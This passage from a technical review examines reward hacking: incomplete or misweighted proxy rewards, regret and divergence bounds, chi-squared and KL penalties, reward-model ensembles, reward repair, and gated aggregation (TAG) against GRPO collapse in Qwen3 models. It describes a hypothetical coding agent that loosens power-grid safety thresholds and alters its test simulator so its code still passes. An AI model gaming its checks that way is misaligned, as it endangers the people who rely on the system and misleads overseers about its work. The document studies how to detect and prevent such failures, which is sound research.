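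The relative loss cannot exceed 100% in any of these cases. The absolute loss can grow without limit in the last two columns, because the best attainable value grows with the number of qualities. In the first column, it stays bounded if the number of measured qualities grows only in proportion to the number of tools.

Coverage also depends on how qualities are counted. Wang and Huang concede that the analyst chooses the number of qualities and argue that only K < N matters, where K is the number of measured qualities and N the total. This is enough for Proposition 1, but the claim about tools relies on the ratio K/N, which counts a trivial interaction between two tools as much as an essential quality. Suppose 100 tools each bring one measured quality of weight 1, and each of the 4,950 pairs brings an unmeasured quality of weight 0.01. Coverage is 2%, but the loss is only 0.25% even with a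 gap close to 1.

Their reply to the suggestion that one evaluator could score an agent's whole performance has a related problem. They count any single score as one dimension, regardless of how many qualities influence it. But the true reward in their model is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. Proposition 1 requires some qualities to have no weight in the reward, and a single number can still give weight to every quality.

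The result also assumes that each quality depends only on its own effort. Wang and Huang accept that shared effort weakens the distortion but maintain that some remains unless the qualities are perfectly correlated. But suppose that, in the two-quality example, each unit of effort on the measured quality also counts as half a unit on the unmeasured one. The designer would then want all the effort on the measured quality, for a total value of 3.41, and the agent chooses that whatever its gap. The distortion disappears even though separate effort on the unmeasured quality would still improve that quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula likewise implies that the bonus should be high when the tasks support each other.

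Wang and Huang report no experiments. They suggest testing the claim directly by giving the same base model tool sets of different sizes and checking whether its unmeasured qualities get worse as the set grows.

### Does adding the missing component help?

If only one quality is missing and someone can measure it accurately, adding it to the reward with the right weight solves the problem. In the two-quality example with a gap of 0.5, a reward weight of 1 on the second quality restores the ideal division of effort. Any weight between 0 and 3 is better than leaving it out. At 3, the effort splits 0.2 to 0.8 and the 5% loss returns with the qualities reversed. Above 3, adding the quality does more harm than omitting it.

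A component that measures something slightly different from the missing quality is less reliable, in line with Baker's result. Suppose the missing quality is the use of relevant citations, and the new component gives equal credit to relevant and irrelevant ones. The agent then has three uses for its effort, with effective weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, and the last, adding irrelevant citations, is worthless. The loss is 5.7%, slightly more than the 5.1% without the component. If irrelevant citations earn only half as much credit as relevant ones, the loss falls to 1.5%. With a gap close to 1, even the component that gives equal credit cuts the loss from 29% to 18%. An imperfect measure is thus most useful when the agent would otherwise neglect the quality completely.

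When many qualities are unmeasured, measuring a few more can increase the loss. In the first column of the coverage table, measuring 33% of the qualities instead of 1% raises the loss from 0.5% to 5.7%, and the loss doesn't fall back to 0.5% until coverage exceeds 96%. In the last column, where the agent cares only about the reward, every increase in coverage reduces the loss.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the outcome depends on how far the qualities still omitted from the proxy can fall. If the earlier example with diminishing returns is extended to three qualities, each with a floor of −3, optimising a proxy for one of them gives a true utility of −37.2. Measuring a second and scoring both as the true utility does raises this to −17.5, still far below the starting value of 0. Their theorem applies to any proxy that leaves something out, so covering nine of ten qualities gives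 no protection if the tenth can fall far enough.

A designer also has to know what to add. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its reward is based on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could add a component that forbids it. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually patch a particular failure once they identify it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

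Their main theorem puts this in terms of information. It concerns an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a proxy fixed in advance. For the result to stay above a chosen safety threshold V, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability q, where q is an upper estimate of the true reward from optimising an unrelated objective.

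This bound depends heavily on q. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, D is 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Fifty components, each defined by 1,000 characters of code at 8 bits per character, carry at most 400,000 bits, which is too few, but a modest dataset of human preferences could be large enough. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they assume that specifying even one safe outcome takes terabytes, which requires q to be extremely small.

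The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. But reward components such as correctness exist because the same standard applies to many outcomes. A second version of the theorem lets the designer generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The bound is then smaller if an agent can reach some group more reliably than any single outcome. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to stay very large, but they argue this from a special case in which either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

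They also suggest updating the reward while the agent works, which resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy. Designers then need to add only the components that the agent's actual behaviour shows are necessary. In the power-grid example, this would work only if somebody noticed the loosened thresholds before a blackout, and nobody would have a reason to look while the outage count was falling.

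## Can the damage be bounded when it cannot be excluded?

When a designer knows which components make up the true reward but gets their weights wrong, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the loss. Other results bound the loss using less information, such as how well the proxy tracks the true reward on familiar behaviour.

### The price of wrong weights

Let w be the true weights, v the proxy weights and Jᵢ a policy's expected return on component i. For any positive number c, the true return splits into two parts:

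Σ wᵢJᵢ = c × Σ vᵢJᵢ + Σ (wᵢ − cvᵢ)Jᵢ.

Now compare the policy that does best on the proxy with the one that is truly best. The first part is c times the proxy return, so the proxy's favourite does at least as well on it. Any loss must come from the second part. There, component i can contribute at most |wᵢ − cvᵢ| times its range, the gap between its highest and lowest expected return across the policy set. So

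loss ≤ Σ |wᵢ − cvᵢ| × rangeᵢ.

If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the proxy weights are (0.6, 0.4) and each component has a range of 10, then setting c = 1 limits the loss to 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The designer can choose c freely, and c = 5/6 lowers the limit to 1.67. Two policies with component returns of (10, 0) and (3.3, 10) nearly reach that limit. The first scores higher on the proxy, by 6 to 5.98, but its true return is 5 and the second's is 6.65, a loss of 1.65.

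The same formula applies when the proxy omits a component. With true weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), proxy weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and c = 0.8, the first two terms vanish and the loss is at most 0.2 times the range of the third component. If that range is 10, the limit is again 2. If nobody knows how far the omitted component can fall, the limit can't be calculated, which is how an incomplete proxy can do unbounded damage.

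If the optimiser ends up ε short of the best proxy return, the bound still holds but rises by c × ε. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of components that somebody can list, and it depends on the range of each component over every policy in the set, including policies that behave very strangely. These ranges are smaller across policies that stay close to familiar behaviour.

### Correlation on familiar behaviour

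Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The correlation, r, is the average product of the two rewards after each is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. The rewards can differ by any amount in states and actions that the policy never visits.

In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated motorway with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when everyone drives normally. A policy trained on average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely but the cars behind them never arrive.

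The bound charges the policy for moving into unfamiliar territory. It measures the distance by the chi-squared divergence, χ². To calculate it, divide the optimised policy's visit count for each state and action by the reference policy's, average this ratio over what the optimised policy does, and subtract 1. With both gains in standard deviations, the theorem is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

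In the proof, the rescaled proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the guaranteed true gain at χ² = 4 is (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375. At χ² = 9 it is (1.5 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = −0.375, so the bound guarantees only that the true loss is at most 0.375. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at χ² = 6.25.

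These numbers are close to what best-of-10 sampling produces. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the best of ten responses gains 1.54 standard deviations, and the divergence is 81/19, or about 4.3. The guarantee stays positive up to about best-of-21, but it is conservative. If the proxy and true scores are jointly normal, best-of-10 raises the true reward by 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23, more than three times the guaranteed amount.

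Reinforcement learning on long responses is a harder case because χ² compounds with length. Suppose training shifts the distribution of each token independently, with a χ² divergence of 0.1. After 100 tokens, the total is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or nearly 14,000. With r = 0.8, the proxy would then have to gain about 70 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, looked for the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Their bound, for a proxy gain of G, is

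true gain ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

The newer bound gives 0.41 instead of 0.375 in the first case and −0.36 instead of −0.375 in the second, so it is a tighter estimate of the gain or loss. But both bounds cross zero at the same point, when χ² = G²/(1 − r²), so the newer one doesn't certify any further policies as improvements.

Both theorems exclude policies that do anything the reference policy never does. The correlation puts no condition on the true reward for such behavior, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. Both also require a value for the correlation r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. If a developer assumes r is 0.8 but it is actually 0.5, the guaranteed gain of 0.375 in the first case becomes a possible loss of 0.46 under the original bound.

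Separate components can make the guarantee much stronger. Liu, Sun and Zheng also study true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with unknown, nonnegative weights. Suppose two features are uncorrelated under the reference policy, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy weights them equally. A correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the true reward then leaves only two possible sets of true weights, about (0.99, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.99).

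A policy that gains 1.06 on both features has a proxy gain of 1.5 and a true gain of 1.2 under either set of weights, however far it has moved from the reference policy. A policy that gains 2.6 on the first feature and loses 0.48 on the second has the same proxy gain, but its true gain under the second set of weights is -0.11. Here the designer can measure the danger directly from the component returns, without using χ². This works only if the list of features is complete.

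### What chi-squared regularisation achieved

The bound suggests training the policy to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. They compared the method with the KL penalty that developers commonly use for language models. That penalty limits how far the policy's choice of action in each state differs from the reference policy's.

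Penalising differences in action choice can miss reward hacking in tasks with many steps. In a glucose task, a policy that gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its choice of actions, but the small changes add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in how often the policies visit each state detects this, because the new policy spends its time in states that the reference policy rarely visits.

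The table gives the median true return over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose returns are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
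| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than its reference, while every policy trained with the χ² penalty did better. In traffic and glucose control, the method captured about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, it captured 11%. For the chatbot, a whole response counts as one action, so comparing visit counts is equivalent to comparing action choices, and the two penalties differ only in their formula. The chatbot's "true" reward is a larger reward model, and its proxy is a smaller one.

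As Liu, Sun and Zheng point out, choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, so a developer without access to that reward might do worse. They picked a value for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward by trying several and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This procedure doesn't use the true reward, but it doesn't show that the true reward has the chosen correlation with the proxy.

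Their policies had similar true returns to those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and better worst-case returns. The version that assumes the features are known did best against the worst weights on those features. Its advantage shrank when the test reward included features missing from training, such as the political cost in the pandemic task.

### KL penalties and rare, extreme scores

For chatbots, the KL penalty did nearly as well as the χ² penalty. How reliable the KL penalty is depends on how often the proxy reward makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and ask how likely large errors are under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

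"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy return and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high proxy score.

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by at least about 10 by producing responses that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases, or above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases.

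| Strategy | KL, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL, exponential tail (e⁻ᵗ) | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000, 1% of the time | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| Scores above 100,000, 0.01% of the time | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 10,000,000 |

The more extreme strategy also has a lower KL divergence when the tail is heavy, whereas under the exponential tail the divergence stays at about 10 and a more extreme strategy gains nothing. χ² is attractive because it grows as the strategy becomes more extreme, as the last column shows. It does so because it penalises large ratios between the two policies' probabilities much more heavily than KL does.

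If the true reward isn't itself heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy earns about the same true reward as the reference policy. Catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues call it, therefore means that the proxy reward rises enormously without improving the true reward, which isn't by itself a disaster.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. They concede that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

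To see which case applies, they used two open reward models to score random text and chatbot text. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise its average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. They tested models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, both from 2024 or earlier, and warn that later reward sources could be heavy-tailed.

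A bounded reward rules out this failure. If every component runs from 0 to 1 and the weights are fixed, no response can get an extremely large score. The policy can still exploit errors within that range, as it does when it answers mathematics problems with short guesses.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A developer can also limit the damage by stopping training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) derives a stopping rule from the geometry of the space of visit counts. In this space, θ is the angle between the directions in which the proxy return and the true return rise fastest.

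At first, an optimiser can move straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the optimiser reaches a boundary, because a policy can't choose an action less than 0% of the time. It then has to turn and follow the boundary. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and at some point the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the current step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. Its angle with the true reward's direction is then at most φ + θ, so the true reward can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently, cos φ is at least sin θ. The developer can measure cos φ, which is the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by its highest possible rate. Training should stop when this ratio drops below sin θ.

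If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the proxy weights are (0.6, 0.4), the angle between the two weight vectors is 11.3 degrees, and its sine is 0.20. So the rule, applied to component returns, allows training to continue until the proxy improves at less than a fifth of its full rate.

Karwowski and colleagues' test is closely related to the correlation bound. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is non-negative exactly when the proxy gain divided by √χ² is at least this sine. They apply the test once, to the whole move away from the reference policy, and measure distance relative to what that policy usually does. Karwowski and colleagues apply it to each step and measure distance in plain visit counts.

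The rule was tested in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, with about 30,000 combinations of settings and proxies. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With early stopping, it never fell, but between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the environment. Reward is lost because the rule has to protect every true reward within the angle θ, so it stops when typically only one of them is about to fall and most of the others would have kept rising.

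The protection also depends on the developer's estimate of the angle θ. If the estimate is too low, the worst-case loss can be as large as with no stopping rule. Overestimating θ only makes training stop too soon.

### When more components raise the correlation

In both bounds, a more accurate proxy leaves more room for optimisation. Averaging several scores can make the proxy more accurate if their errors differ. Suppose the true reward has variance 1 under the reference policy, and each score equals the true reward plus an unrelated error that also has variance 1. One such score has correlation 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the true reward. The last column shows how far a policy with a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations can move before the bound allows a loss.

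| Proxy | Error variance | Correlation | Largest safe χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 1 | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| Average of four, independent errors | 0.25 | 0.89 | 11.3 |
| Average of four, half the error variance shared | 0.625 | 0.78 | 5.9 |
| Average of a very large number, half shared | 0.5 | 0.82 | 6.8 |

Averaging scores reduces the independent part of their error but not the shared part. If half the error variance is shared, the correlation cannot exceed 0.82 however many scores are averaged. Averaging four scores with independent errors gives a higher correlation.

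Components that measure different qualities also help, by raising the reward function's correlation with the true reward. If the true reward is the sum of four uncorrelated qualities with equal variance, measuring one of them gives a correlation of 0.5, measuring two gives 0.71 and measuring three gives 0.87. But adding an irrelevant component to those three, with the same variance and weight, lowers the correlation to 0.75.

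All these correlations describe the reference policy's behaviour. Optimisation favours responses that score well on every component at once, so it will tend to find any errors the components share.

Research on reward-model ensembles, which average several models trained to predict the same human preferences, found this pattern early. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five models with different random seeds and fine-tuning each five times. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time.

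Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, and ensembles whose models had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose models differed only in fine-tuning. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score in the ensemble did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Taking the minimum protects a quality that only one component measures, but that advantage doesn't apply here because all the models in an ensemble estimate the same thing.

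Even the best ensembles didn't stop reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote very short ones, policies trained for summary quality wrote long ones, and chatbots trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. All five reward models gave these habits high scores, so their average score was high too. Disagreement between the models grew during training and could have been used as a warning of other errors, but errors shared by all the models don't cause disagreement.

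Later researchers looked for ensembles that needed less compute or were more varied. *UMM-RM* describes several of these efforts, including a design with one shared network and several output layers, and work that stresses the need for diverse reward signals. In their chatbot experiments, Liu, Sun and Zheng found that an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true return and had a lower worst-case return than their own method.

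Scores for separate attributes might supply that diversity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues first trained two reward models separately, one on preferences and one on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and averaged their scores (*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, 2025). They tested the average on prompts unlike those in the training data, using a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality.

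In reinforcement learning, the judge's score rose steadily with the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the average did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. A model with separate scores for quality and length also failed, as the judge's score fell during reinforcement learning.

They then trained one network with two output layers, one for preferences and one for attributes. The judge's score now rose throughout, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses. Using the preference output alone worked about as well as averaging both outputs, which suggests that most of the benefit came from learning to recognise the attributes rather than from combining the scores.

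Their theorem offers less protection than the experiments suggest. It guarantees that a response's average attribute score is at least c times its preference score minus ε, for some constants c and ε. It assumes, among other things, that the two kinds of score are positively correlated overall and that the network's internal features are bounded. Bounded features limit both scores, so a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any pair of scores. The theorem therefore restricts exploitation only if ε is small. It also applies to the model's predicted attribute scores, which can share errors with the preference score.

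### Repairing a reward after it fails

Instead of making the proxy more accurate from the start, people can correct the errors that an optimiser finds. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) propose a method that repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
2. Collect examples of its behaviour and of a reference policy's behaviour.
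3. Ask people which example in each pair they prefer.
4. Learn a correction from their answers and add it to the original proxy.

The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high, and leaves the proxy alone where it already agrees with people.

If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of examples without mistakes, judging each example by its regret, meaning how much worse its actions are than the best available ones. It also assumes that the repaired reward agrees with all their answers and that training finds the optimal policy for that reward.

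Under these assumptions, the trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its examples have no regret under that reward, and none of the reference policy's examples ranks above them. The policy hasn't changed since the previous round, so people have already judged these same pairs, and the repaired reward agrees with their judgements. This means people never prefer the reference policy's examples. Therefore, none of the trained policy's examples has more true regret than any of the reference policy's, and the trained policy's expected true return is at least as high.

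Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from this that the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable, in the strict sense, on the policy set containing only the trained policy and the reference policy. That set has one pair to compare, so the claim means only that the repaired reward doesn't reverse the true reward's ranking of the two policies.

As in the two-state system earlier, adding one policy can break the guarantee. Suppose the reference policy has a return of 1 on both rewards and the trained policy has a return of 2 on both. A third policy might have a repaired return of 1.5 and a true return of 0. Moving from the reference policy to this one raises the repaired return and lowers the true one, so the pair of rewards is hackable on the set of three policies. A training run that ended slightly short of the optimum could produce such a policy, and nobody would have compared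 its behaviour with any other policy's. If the reference policy acts at random, the guarantee ensures only that the trained policy does no worse than random.

A second theorem covers a version of the method that explores more widely. It applies when the true return is a weighted sum of known features and people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound on total regret over T rounds then grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the bound on average regret per round is about ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. Like the bound for wrong weights, this result requires a complete list of features, and it does not rule out losses during learning.

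The experiments used the version without the extra exploration, so the second theorem doesn't apply to them. The first doesn't strictly apply either, because the simulated answers were noisy and depended on returns, not regret. The method still matched or beat every alternative in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, and the final policies outperformed the reference policy in all four. When policies were trained on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair process, the true return stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the glucose task.

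## Does a property of the reward survive training?

Training does not always produce the policy with the highest expected reward. GRPO learns from group-relative advantages, so whether it reinforces a response depends on the other responses in the group. Training can therefore settle on guessing even when correct solutions have a higher expected reward than guesses. An aggregation rule can also give guesses a higher average reward when the designer would much prefer correct solutions. Li and colleagues study both problems.

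### An easy component and a hard one

They use the same three-action model as in their convergence guarantee, where the policy can do something useless, guess, or try to solve the problem. Correctness is the primary component and brevity the auxiliary one. Guessing always earns the brevity point and earns the correctness point with probability η, the compatibility of the two components. Solving earns both points with probability η. When it doesn't, it still earns the correctness point with probability ρ, the primary success rate, and otherwise earns nothing.

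With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Guessing | Solving |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Short only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |

Suppose the true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. Solving is then worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.83, and guessing is worth 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. But if the aggregate is a plain average, guessing earns 0.55 and solving 0.505. Solving earns 0.045 less because it gets nothing in 9% of cases, whereas guessing always gets at least half a point.

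An aggregation rule is symmetric if swapping the two scores leaves the result unchanged. Theorem 1 covers every symmetric rule that gives a higher reward for one point than for none and never lowers the reward when a score improves. If η and ρ are both below 1, training with such a rule drives the probability of guessing to one from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. Like the convergence guarantee, the theorem concerns GRPO's average updates.

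In one of the paper's simulations, the policy starts with a 50% probability of taking a useless action, 5% of guessing and 45% of solving. Solving becomes more likely at first, because both it and guessing beat the useless action, and GRPO changes common actions faster than rare ones. Once the useless action has almost disappeared, solving and guessing are compared only with each other. Advantages sum to zero, so one of the two must then have a positive average advantage and the other a negative one. Guessing always has the higher average, because its rewards are at least as good as those of solving in every comparable case. The probability of guessing reaches 99% after 10,235 updates, and the true reward, which had been rising, falls towards 0.19.

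This outcome counts as hacking only under some true rewards. If the true reward puts weight w on correctness and u on brevity, solving is better than guessing when ρw > u, which holds here because 0.81 > 0.1. A designer who values the two components equally should want the policy to guess, so in that case the training in Theorem 1 works as intended.

### Crediting brevity only when the answer is correct

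Li and colleagues call their gated rule Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). It makes one component the anchor and gives credit for the other only when a response satisfies the anchor. For two yes-or-no components and a gating weight λ, the reward is

anchor × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 and correctness as the anchor, a short correct response earns 1, a long correct response earns 0.5, and a wrong response earns 0 at any length. On average, guessing earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and solving earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. The gate leaves the average for solving unchanged but removes the 0.45 that guessing used to earn from short, wrong answers, so solving now earns more than guessing.

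Theorem 2 guarantees that, for every positive λ, training under this rule converges on solving, provided that η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. A short, wrong response now has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. Successful solutions keep a positive average advantage, however rare they are.

A single group of eight responses shows the difference. Six are short, wrong guesses. The other two are long attempts to solve the problem, only one of which succeeds. In the model, GRPO raises or lowers an action's score in proportion to the summed advantages of the responses that used it.

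| Rule | Each guess | Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Six guesses together | Two attempts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +2.27 | −2.27 |
| Each component normalised separately | +0.20 | +0.91 | −2.11 | +1.20 | −1.20 |
| TAG | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −2.27 | +2.27 |

Separate normalisation gives the successful attempt a larger advantage than any one guess. But the penalty for the failed attempt discourages the model from trying to solve the problem, and it outweighs that gain. If the failed attempt had been a seventh guess, every response would have earned one point. Equal weights and separate normalisation would both give all eight responses an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the one correct answer.

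### How the method picks its anchor

A designer who knows that correctness matters most can choose it as the anchor. For other cases, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the original model on each component alone for 300 steps and measuring how much each copy's behaviour changes. The component that causes the least change becomes the anchor. They expect an exploitable component to pull the policy towards something the original model almost never did, such as giving the same answer to every problem.

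They measure the movement with reverse KL per token, which samples responses from the newly trained copy and checks how unlikely the original model was to write them. Forward KL samples from the original model instead, so a new habit barely changes it. If training moves 5% of responses to a new behaviour, the forward KL from this change is at most 0.051, however rare the behaviour was in the original model. The reverse KL is at least 0.49 if the original model behaved that way one time in a million, and at least 0.84 if one time in a billion.

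Training on correctness moved the model less in all eight comparisons, which covered mathematics and programming on two Qwen3 models. For the smaller model, reverse KL per token was 3.47 after training on brevity and 0.29 after training on correctness. In the closest comparison, correctness gave 0.52 and the other reward gave 1.46. Using forward KL instead would have made brevity the anchor for the larger model.

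### Results on mathematics and code

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a set of hard mathematics problems. The primary component always rewarded correctness. In one setting, the auxiliary component was the 200-token brevity reward from the opening example. In the other, it rewarded any negative final answer. This imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved within four attempts (pass@4).

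| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| TAG | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

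Correctness-only training is a more useful comparison than the base models. The base models' responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off many of them.

With equal weights, which rewarded brevity unconditionally, both models wrote about nine tokens per response. TAG stayed within 3 to 5 points of correctness-only training and shortened the responses by 33% and 44%. It also produced more responses that were both short and correct than equal weights did (16% against 12% for the smaller model and 33% against 21% for the larger one).

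A standard KL penalty did not solve the problem. The equal-weight runs still collapsed when the coefficient was small, and the models barely improved on the base model when it was large.

The programming results were similar. When the auxiliary component rewarded fast programs, the 1.7B model trained with equal weights solved 9.6% of problems within four attempts, compared with 32.5% when trained on correctness only and 35.5% with TAG. When the auxiliary component rewarded programs that exit almost immediately, the model trained with equal weights solved none.

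The failure also occurred in a larger model. For most of the run, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with equal weights and the negative-answer reward performed about as well as one trained only on correctness. Its single-attempt accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training.

The brevity results were less clear on two Llama models, where the limit was 128 tokens. Training on correctness alone scored 76.6% on single attempts for both models, while TAG scored 65.7% and 62.7%. Several other rules still scored 55% to 62%, because the models learned to reason within the limit.

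### Why small weights and the minimum fail

Giving an auxiliary component a small weight may not limit its influence under GRPO, because GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the rewards. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, a correct answer gets nine times the reward of a short one, but on a hard prompt the group may contain no correct responses. If two of eight responses are short and the other six get no reward, the two short ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. These advantages are the same whether brevity has a weight of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.001.

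Such groups are common. The 1.7B base model solved 6.8% of held-out problems on a single attempt. If every problem were equally hard, 57% of groups of eight responses would contain no correct response. Variation in difficulty raises that share.

In the two-component model, this effect can make training favor the strategy with the lower expected reward. Suppose that no response can be both short and correct, and that solving succeeds 30% of the time. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for shortness, solving has an expected reward of 0.27 and guessing has 0.10. If the policy starts at 30% useless, 60% guessing and 10% solving, GRPO's average updates still converge on guessing. Li and colleagues found numerically that the same happens from this starting point for every weight ratio they tried, down to one in a thousand.

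Without the division by the standard deviation, the updates in this model converge on solving whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Here the ratio is 0.11 and ρ is 0.3, so the updates converge on solving. But this condition doesn't give a single safe weight for a whole training set, because ρ varies from prompt to prompt and can be close to zero. With equal weights, removing the division did not prevent the collapse on either Qwen3 model.

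The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked for the 4B model with the negative-answer reward. On the 1.7B model, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. Smaller weights only delayed this, so a weight that works on one model may fail on another.

The minimum has the opposite weakness. It gives no credit to a short wrong answer, so Theorem 1 does not apply, but it also gives none to a long correct answer. In the model, guessing and solving both earn the full reward with probability η and nothing otherwise, so training favours whichever was more common at the start.

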